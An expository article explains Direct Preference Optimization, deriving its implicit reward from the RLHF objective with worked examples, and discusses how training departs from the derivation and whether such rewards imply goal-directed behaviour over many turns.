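# The implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization, and whether DPO can produce goal-directed behaviour over many turns

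## How language models are trained on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the leading way to train a model on such judgements. DPO keeps the aim of RLHF but drops most of its components, so this section explains RLHF first.

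### From text predictor to policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole response, written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for them, any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over possible outputs is called a "policy". A language model is therefore a policy over text.

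Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge but little ability to select what to write. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Later stages, called post-training, train the model to select among the things it could write.

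The first of these is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights so that each token of those responses becomes more probable. This trains the model to imitate the responses, so a person or another model has to write good ones. Judging which of two responses is better is often easier than writing a good one.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

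A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y<sub>w</sub> (the winner) and a rejected response y<sub>l</sub> (the loser). In the classic procedure, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a person picks one. Today a strong language model often picks instead, according to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

A model can learn things from preference pairs that it doesn't learn by imitating the preferred responses. In *Olmo 3*, a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) further trained a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters to imitate responses from a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same responses with worse ones from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, and trained with DPO, the score rose to 72.9. They treated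 the Qwen3 32B response as the preferred one in every pair, without judging the pairs individually.

A heap of choices is not yet a score, and most methods get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on their rewards as follows:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

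Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predictions. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward, and the rewards for two different prompts have no common zero.

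The model is a fairly strong assumption about judges. If judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce their choices.

### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF first fits a reward model. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities. They then train it on the preference pairs to minimise

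$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. The loss is large when the network scores the rejected response above the preferred one, and shrinks as the gap opens in the right direction. The finished network can score responses that no judge has ever seen, though nothing guarantees that it scores them well.

In the second stage the language model itself trains against that score. The objective is

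$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for departing from a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π<sub>ref</sub>, even where moving further away would increase the reward.

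The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. If training moves the policy far enough from such text, the policy will produce poor responses that score high, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

Ordinary supervised training cannot maximise this objective directly, because gradients cannot pass through the discrete step of sampling tokens. The standard tool is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the penalty. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to worse, with a cap that discourages large changes in any one update. The policy then generates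 a new batch. A more recent variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), omits the critic and compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt.

In one current recipe, Ettinger and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the reinforcement learning stage and saw neither instability nor over-optimisation. But much of their reward came from automatic checks of mathematics, code and compliance with explicit instructions, and these checks are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences.

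### Tokens, responses and trajectories

In the setup described so far, a response receives its reward as soon as it is complete. But many uses of language models take several turns. Suppose a customer tells a support assistant that their internet connection keeps dropping. The assistant could ask which lights are flashing on the router, or it could immediately give instructions for a factory reset. The customer replies, the assistant writes again, and after some minutes the connection works or the customer gives up.

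In reinforcement learning terms, the conversation so far is the state and the assistant's next message is the action. The reward here is 1 if the connection works at the end and 0 otherwise. The value function gives the expected future reward from a state, and the Q-function gives the expected future reward after the assistant takes a particular action in that state. If asking about the lights leads to a working connection 70% of the time and giving the reset instructions does so 40% of the time, their Q-values are 0.7 and 0.4. If the assistant asks the question in a third of such conversations and gives the instructions in the rest, the value of the state is 0.5. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so the question has an advantage of 0.2 and the instructions −0.1. All these numbers depend on how the assistant behaves afterwards as well as on the customer,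 since a good question helps little if the assistant ignores the answer.

One can also divide the same conversation more finely, treating each token as an action and all the text before it as the state. Within a single message, each action fully determines the next state, because the token is added to the text. Alternatively, one can treat a whole response as a single action that ends the episode. The RLHF objective above has this form, with a prompt, a response and a reward. The longest unit is the trajectory, the full record of the conversation, including the customer's replies. The policy generates only part of a trajectory, and the same opening message can end well with one customer and badly with another.

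What a model can learn from a comparison depends on whether the judge compares single tokens, replies or whole conversations. A judge who compares two first replies to the customer may well prefer the reset instructions to a question, because they look more helpful. A judge who compares two finished conversations can see which one ended with a working connection, but not which message made the difference, which is the problem of credit assignment. Comparing single tokens would avoid this problem, but a judge can seldom tell what one token will lead to.

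"Multi-turn" preference data does not have to compare trajectories. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 260,000 prompts for their chat model's DPO stage, including 10,000 with synthetic multi-turn conversations. The two conversations in each multi-turn pair differ only in the final response, so this is response-level data with a long prompt. The team built the pairs this way to avoid ambiguity about which turn made one conversation better.

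### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance, while online training keeps drawing new outputs from the model as it changes. RLHF combines the two by training a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons and then training the policy online against it. The reward model therefore scores the policy's newest responses, but these scores are extrapolations that no judge has checked.

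In its original form, DPO trains entirely offline, on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. If no pair contains an assistant that asks about the router's lights, the loss includes no direct evidence about that question, and the model never tries it during training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes DPO as giving up exploration in return for simplicity and stability.

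Preference training can combine features of offline and online methods. For its small LFM2 models, Liquid AI sampled five responses per conversation from the fine-tuned model and had a panel of language models score them. It then chose the best response as the winner and the worst as the loser, with existing reference responses also included among the candidates. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), this left about 700,000 conversations, on which the company trained with variants of the DPO loss. The training was offline because the dataset was fixed, but many of the responses came from the model that the training started from. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online version of DPO that samples two responses from the current policy for each example. A separately trained reward model ranks them, although DPO was meant to remove the need for an explicit reward model. Mistral reports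 that the online version matched human preferences significantly better than the offline one.

### What DPO changed, and who uses it now

Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the two stages of RLHF can be combined into one. The DPO loss needs only the preference pairs, the policy and the frozen reference policy, so training requires no separate reward model, critic or sampling. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6* and the accompanying book chapter, others found data and settings that worked, including surprisingly low learning rates, only in about autumn 2023. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct then all used DPO or a variant of it.

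Three years on, DPO remains common, usually as one stage among several. The Olmo 3 models are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In a single-run comparison at 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning alone averaged 70.1, fine-tuning with DPO 72.7, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning 71.9, and all three together 74.1. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a one-billion-parameter model, describes a short DPO run after distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and before three rounds of reinforcement learning.

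Other developers do not use DPO. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, instructions and tool use, and ends with RLHF. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also puts RLHF after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models with fine-tuning and GRPO, then merging them into one by distillation. The choice of method roughly tracks model size. The models from 2025 and 2026 that used DPO or a variant of it (Olmo 3, LFM2, Ministral 3 and Limite 1B) have at most 32 billion parameters, while Rufus-Air and Nemotron 3 Super have more than 100 billion. Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, thinks most laboratories can afford methods with higher peak performance, and calls DPO "a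 path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". Published recipes are only a partial sample, since many developers disclose little about post-training.

The Amazon and NVIDIA recipes use reinforcement learning for long tasks, such as software engineering, and end with preference training to improve open-ended quality. This is only weak evidence that DPO is poorly suited to long interactions, because software tasks also come with tests that supply a reward automatically, which is reason enough to use reinforcement learning there.

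Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", but two questions remain open. The first is what that hidden reward is and how it compares with the score of a separately trained reward model. The second is whether a loss computed on a fixed set of comparisons can make a model steer a long conversation towards an outcome. The questions are linked because, if DPO optimises a reward, its effect over many turns depends on how much that reward reflects later turns. A reward based on how helpful a reply seems when read alone would be higher for the reset instructions, while a reward based on how such conversations end would be higher for the question about the lights. The same loss could in principle produce either, depending on what the judges compared and what they knew when they chose.

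## Deriving the implicit reward from the RLHF objective

DPO's implicit reward comes from solving the RLHF objective with algebra instead of reinforcement learning. The solution is a formula for the best policy under any given reward. Rearranging this formula gives a reward for any given policy, which is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues published the derivation in 2023, and Lambert writes out every line of the algebra in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

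### The best policy under the KL penalty

Take a single prompt x and suppose that the reward r(x, y) of every response is already fixed. The RLHF objective subtracts the KL penalty from the average reward. Both are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit inside one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

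Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves the winning policy the same:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Since r/β equals the logarithm of e<sup>r/β</sup>, it can move into the denominator of the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

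This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. But a KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and the denominators for all the possible responses do not add up to one. They add up to the partition function:

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing each denominator by Z(x) produces a proper distribution, π*. Subtracting log Z(x) outside the average makes up for the division:

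$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)-\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward, but not on π, so only the first term affects which policy is best. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for π* to earlier reinforcement learning research going back to at least 2007.

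The formula multiplies each reference probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | e<sup>r</sup> | Product | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.22 |
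| C | 0.1 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The products add up to 1.6, which is the partition function, and dividing by it gives the best policy. The last column comes from the next step of the derivation. C has the highest reward, but the best policy writes it only a quarter of the time. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 1.39 and a penalty of ln 10, about 2.30, for a total of −0.92. The unchanged reference policy gets a reward of 0.35 and no penalty. The best policy gets a reward of 0.61 and a penalty of 0.14, for a total of 0.47. A smaller β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference policy. At β = 0.5 the best probabilities are 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47, and at β = 2 they are 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16.

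Without any penalty, the best policy writes C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse onto one response follows from maximising reward alone, even if the reward is correct and exploration is good. They read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and e<sup>r/β</sup> as the evidence that updates it. On this reading, no agent needs to pursue the reward. In the example, a program could draw responses from the reference policy, keep every C, half of the Bs and a quarter of the As, and discard the rest. The remaining responses would be distributed exactly according to π*.

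The derivation allows π to be any probability distribution, but a real network has a limited number of weights and can represent only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines this mismatch.

### From the policy back to the reward

In practice, the formula can't be used to build the best policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and there are too many to compute it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible responses of exactly 200 tokens.

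Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing Z(x) by using the formula in the other direction. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term is still unknown. However, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

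$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The remaining term for each response, β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), is the implicit reward, written r̂. In the example it is ln(0.375/0.6) ≈ −0.47 for A, ln(0.375/0.3) ≈ 0.22 for B and ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.92 for C. Each is lower than the true reward by ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47, which leaves the predictions about judges unchanged. For example, C's reward exceeds A's by 1.39 on either scale, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers C to A is 80% on both.

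The same cancellation works when judges rank several responses instead of choosing between two. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Lambert notes that developers use this version far less than the pairwise one.

### The loss and its gradient

The equation above describes the best policy π*, which nobody has yet. DPO puts the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in its place (θ stands for the network's weights) and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

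$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the separate network's score. DPO is reward modelling in which the score must take the form of a log-ratio of two policies. Because of that restriction, the best policy for the fitted reward is π<sub>θ</sub> itself, so no further training is needed.

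DPO needs four log-probabilities for each pair: the winner's and the loser's under the policy, and the same two under the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute both of its log-probabilities for every pair before training, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. For each response, the original code also returns β times the policy's log-probability minus the reference policy's, under the name "rewards".

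The gradient shows what each pair does to the policy. Write u for the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u) times the derivative of u, and the reference probabilities drop out of the latter because they are constants. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

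Training moves the model's parameters against this gradient. The bracket on the right pushes towards a higher probability for the winner and a lower one for the loser. The weight in front scales this push and equals the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the judge prefers the loser. (The appendix of the 2023 paper swaps winner and loser in this weight; the main text and Lambert's version are correct.) When training starts, the policy and the reference policy are usually the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight is near zero for a pair that the implicit reward already orders correctly by a wide margin, and near one for a pair that it orders incorrectly by a wide margin.

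The weight also allows training to converge. In the example, judges prefer C to A in 80% of comparisons and A to C in 20%. Once the policy reaches its optimum, a comparison that C wins has a weight of 0.2 and one that A wins has a weight of 0.8. The total pushes towards C (0.8 × 0.2) and A (0.2 × 0.8) are both 0.16, so they cancel. If every comparison had the same weight, the push towards C would always be four times as strong as the push towards A, and the probability of A would keep falling towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted objective like this on summarisation, and the model wrote little except the word "when", repeated over and over.

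This balance needs some disagreement among the judgements. If the dataset contains each pair only once, no opposing judgement of that pair counteracts the push towards the winner. This is one way actual training departs from the derivation.

### Which reward the derivation recovers

The implicit rewards in the example differ from the true ones by a constant, so the derivation has not recovered the true rewards themselves. Rafailov and colleagues make precise what it does recover. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt alone:

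$$r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$$

Equivalent reward functions form a class. For instance, adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C gives another function in the same class, but adding 5 to the reward of C alone does not.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same best policy under the KL penalty, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both Z(x) and every product in the table by e<sup>f(x)/β</sup>, so the probabilities don't change. Comparisons therefore cannot determine which reward in a class is the true one, but any of them gives the same best policy.

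Theorem 1 of the paper then says that every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) for some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. To find it, take any reward in the class, work out its best policy, and subtract β log Z(x):

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

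The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class. Each class has only one such member. If there were two, with policies π and π′, they would differ by some f(x), and π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) times e<sup>f(x)/β</sup> for every response. Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so that factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

The member that DPO selects is the one whose partition function equals one:

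$$\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=1$$

In the example, the terms are 0.6 × 0.625, 0.3 × 1.25 and 0.1 × 2.5, which come to 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. These are the probabilities of the best policy, so they have to add up to one. The condition also means that the implicit rewards for a prompt cannot all be positive, because a policy can raise the probability of some responses only by lowering that of others.

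Rafailov and colleagues conclude that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. They are right about which rewards the form can express, because it covers every distinction that comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model could reveal. The theorem does not guarantee that training on a finite dataset will find the right policy, or that the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

### Scores for different prompts

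The term that DPO removes, β log Z(x), is the highest total, reward minus penalty, that any policy can reach on the prompt. In the example it is ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47, which the best policy achieved above. Rafailov and colleagues call it the soft value function of the reference policy. They point out that leaving this term out of PPO does not change the best policy but can make the gradients very noisy, which is one reason for training a critic.

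An implicit reward is therefore the true reward minus a baseline that depends on the prompt. Suppose a second prompt has two possible responses, D and E, each with a reference probability of 0.5 and the same true reward as C, ln 4. Because D and E are equally good, the best policy equals the reference policy and both implicit rewards are 0, whereas C has an implicit reward of 0.92. Even B, whose true reward is half that of D, has an implicit reward of 0.22, so sorting the five responses by implicit reward would place B above D and E.

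When the reference policy already generates good responses to a prompt, the baseline is high and good responses have an implicit reward close to zero. A high implicit reward can therefore mean that a response is excellent, or only that it is better than what the reference policy usually generates for that prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also describes DPO as able to express the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which covers DPO-trained models and other reward models, allows the partition function to be dropped only when comparing responses to the same prompt.

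In the support conversation from the previous section, the prompt is everything written so far, so it differs depending on whether the assistant opened by asking about the router's lights or by sending the reset instructions. The implicit rewards of the next replies therefore have different baselines, and comparing them does not show which opening message left the customer better off.

### A measure of change from the reference policy

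The implicit reward of a response is positive if training made the response more probable than under the reference policy, and negative if training made it less probable. Two responses that are equally probable after training can therefore have different implicit rewards. In the example, A and B both have probability 0.375 under the best policy, but A's implicit reward is −0.47 because its probability fell from 0.6, while B's is 0.22 because its probability rose from 0.3. C is the least probable of the three but has the highest implicit reward, because its probability rose by the largest factor.

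Computing the implicit reward therefore takes both the trained policy and the reference model, as *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, notes. When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* sets the reference probability of every response to 1, which leaves only the trained policy's log-probability. In the example, this would tie A and B at −0.98 and put C last at −1.39, although C is the best response. The ranking changes because the trained policy's probabilities still depend on the reference policy's, and only dividing by the reference probabilities removes that dependence.

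Using the wrong reference policy with the trained model also gives a different reward. If the reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, the same trained policy has implicit rewards of 0.12 for A and B and −0.29 for C. When Rafailov and colleagues don't have the original fine-tuned model, they make a reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses.

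The size of the implicit reward depends on β, which Rafailov and colleagues set to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At β = 0.1, a response has an implicit reward of 1 only if training made it about 22,000 times as probable. For a 200-token response, this requires the probability of each token to rise by only about 5% on average.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) apply this reading in practice in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They call the difference between a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities and its base model's the "behavior delta", and they add the delta from a small pair of models to a large base model's log-probabilities. In one example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model answers with a place, but not reliably the right one. The small base model also gives high probability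 to his year of birth, so the ratio between the two models favours places over years. Applying this ratio to the large base model, which has the facts but does not stick to the question, produces the correct city.

Across three model families and two datasets, this combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large one, as judged by GPT-4. The Yo-Yo Ma case also shows that a high implicit reward doesn't necessarily mean an answer is correct. The small models' ratio favours wrong cities along with the right one, because fine-tuning changed the kind of answer given.

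### Every policy has an implicit reward

The models in that experiment were not trained with DPO. The Llama-2 chat models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the Vicuna models were trained to imitate users' conversations with ChatGPT. Mitchell and colleagues could still compute implicit rewards for them, because the definition applies to a policy almost regardless of how it was produced.

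Take any policy π and any reference policy with the same support, meaning that both give a probability above zero to the same responses. Language models that share a vocabulary normally meet this condition, since they give at least a tiny probability to every token. Choose any positive β and define the reward as β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). The partition function for this reward is

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

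and the formula for the best policy gives back π. Every policy is therefore the best possible policy for its own implicit reward. Mitchell and colleagues say as much, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) states it as a theorem about any fine-tuned model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on a type of model widely used to generate images, likewise introduces the implicit reward as something one can define from any policy.

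If a support assistant sends reset instructions 99% of the time regardless of the conversation, even when the connection already works, and the reference policy sends them 30% of the time, then at β = 1 the instructions have an implicit reward of ln(0.99/0.3), or about 1.19. If the assistant has reduced the probabilities of all other replies in proportion, each has an implicit reward of about −4.25. The assistant is optimal for this reward under the RLHF objective. A model trained on preferences decided by coin tosses would also be optimal for its implicit reward, as would a model with scrambled weights. The reference policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. During DPO, the policy is optimal for its implicit reward at every training step, and training changes that reward.

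Supervised fine-tuning also produces an implicit reward, so having one does not distinguish preference training from imitation. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that this reward has the same form as DPO's. They derive the usual fine-tuning loss from an objective for matching an expert's behaviour. Their derivation depends on a particular measure of distance between distributions and on an assumption about the initial reward, but the one-line calculation above is enough to show that an implicit reward exists after fine-tuning.

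The general form of this point appears in an AI safety debate about utility functions. Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, gives the example of a creature that just twitches. One can always assign it a utility function that is high when it makes exactly those twitches. Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, says that Shah misses an important connection between coherent choice and goals, but accepts his argument as technically sound.

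A measure of goal-directedness has to rule such cases out. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* by scoring how well a utility function over selected variables predicts a system's behaviour, and by allowing those variables to exclude the system's own actions. If the actions are included and the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would be uninformative. The implicit reward is such a function, because it scores the model's own text using the model's own probabilities. Evidence of a goal would have to come from outside the text, such as whether the customer's connection works at the end and whether the assistant changes course when the first fix fails.

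Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right description even of RLHF. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term degrades language models, while methods that move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. On their view, RLHF succeeds because it moves the model towards such a target, and calling the process reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". Their claim about the KL term is weaker than it was in 2022. The Olmo 3 team trained without the KL penalty and saw no instability, although much of their reward came from automatic checks. The theoretical optimum without the penalty is a collapsed distribution, but a training run can stop well before reaching it. Still, the mathematics of π* is the same under both descriptions, so it cannot show that a trained model represents the reward internally or plans to obtain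 it.

DPO's implicit reward is still meaningful, because DPO adjusts the log-ratio to fit recorded choices. The scrambled model and the coin-toss model also have implicit rewards, but those would predict a judge's choices no better than chance. The claim that a DPO model is "secretly a reward model" can therefore be tested by checking how often the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward in pairs the model has not trained on.

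## When the trained model departs from the derivation

Minimising the DPO loss gives the best policy for the RLHF objective if judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover every response, and the network can represent that policy. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and each violation affects the implicit reward differently.

Some odd results can occur even when DPO works as derived. In the running example, judges prefer B to A in two comparisons out of three, yet at β = 2 the best policy writes A 49% of the time and B only 35%. The reference policy strongly favours A, and the penalty for departing from it is large enough to keep A ahead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat such cases as a hidden flaw in DPO. They show that the best RLHF policy favours the preferred response only if the reward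 gap, divided by β, outweighs the reference policy's preference for the other response. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when this condition fails. The condition is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because with Bradley-Terry judgements and an unrestricted policy, the best RLHF policy still minimises the expected DPO loss, whichever response it favours. A poor reference policy combined with a large β gives a poor result under both methods.

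### Responses that no pair contains

Suppose that the dataset compares A with B many times but never includes C. The DPO loss then depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B, and very different policies can have the same difference (β is 1 again):

| Policy (A, B, C) | Predicted chance that B beats A | Implicit reward of C | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
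| 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 67% | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 67% | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 67% | −2.30 | 0.13 |

All three policies have the same loss, although the first is the best policy from the derivation and the second puts 90% of its probability on C, which no judge has compared with anything. The data therefore don't determine C's implicit reward. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a version of this example in which C is far worse than the other two responses, and shows that the DPO loss can improve while the model writes mostly C. If the response missing from the comparisons is instead the best one, nothing in the loss directly raises its probability, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out.

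RLHF would penalize the second policy because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. That policy writes C nine times out of ten, and each time the training program subtracts ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.20, from C's score. The reward model's score for C is also a guess, but this policy would be the best one only if that guess exceeded A's score by 4.68, equivalent to predicting that C beats A 99% of the time. Under the true rewards, the policy's reward minus penalty is −0.48, compared with 0.35 for the unchanged reference policy. DPO computes log-ratios only for A and B, so it never applies a penalty to C.

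Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a sum over only the responses in the dataset, repeat the derivation, and get exactly the same DPO loss. The loss therefore follows from this weaker objective as much as from the original one. Solving the weaker objective for the example's true rewards gives probabilities of about 0.055, 0.055 and 0.89, very close to the second policy in the table. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) likewise traces the problem to an oversimplified penalty. Restoring the full penalty fixes the problem in theory, but that penalty is a sum over every possible response, so in practice it has to be approximated.

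Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) generalize the three-response case in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the reference policy gives C zero probability and that DPO's implicit reward is almost exact on A and B. The small remaining error still allows a policy that sometimes produces C, which makes that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. DPO's guarantee therefore needs what they call global coverage, a limit on how many times more probable any response can be under any policy that training might produce than under the reference policy. RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the RLHF policy's divergence is at most 2R/β.

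This guarantee for RLHF is loose, since it allows a divergence of 100 when scores lie between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1. Song and colleagues also concede that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model gave C an unbounded score. They rule this out because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas a log-ratio has no natural limit.

One repair adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model. It needs no new preference judgements. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the repair reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, which was still below PPO's.

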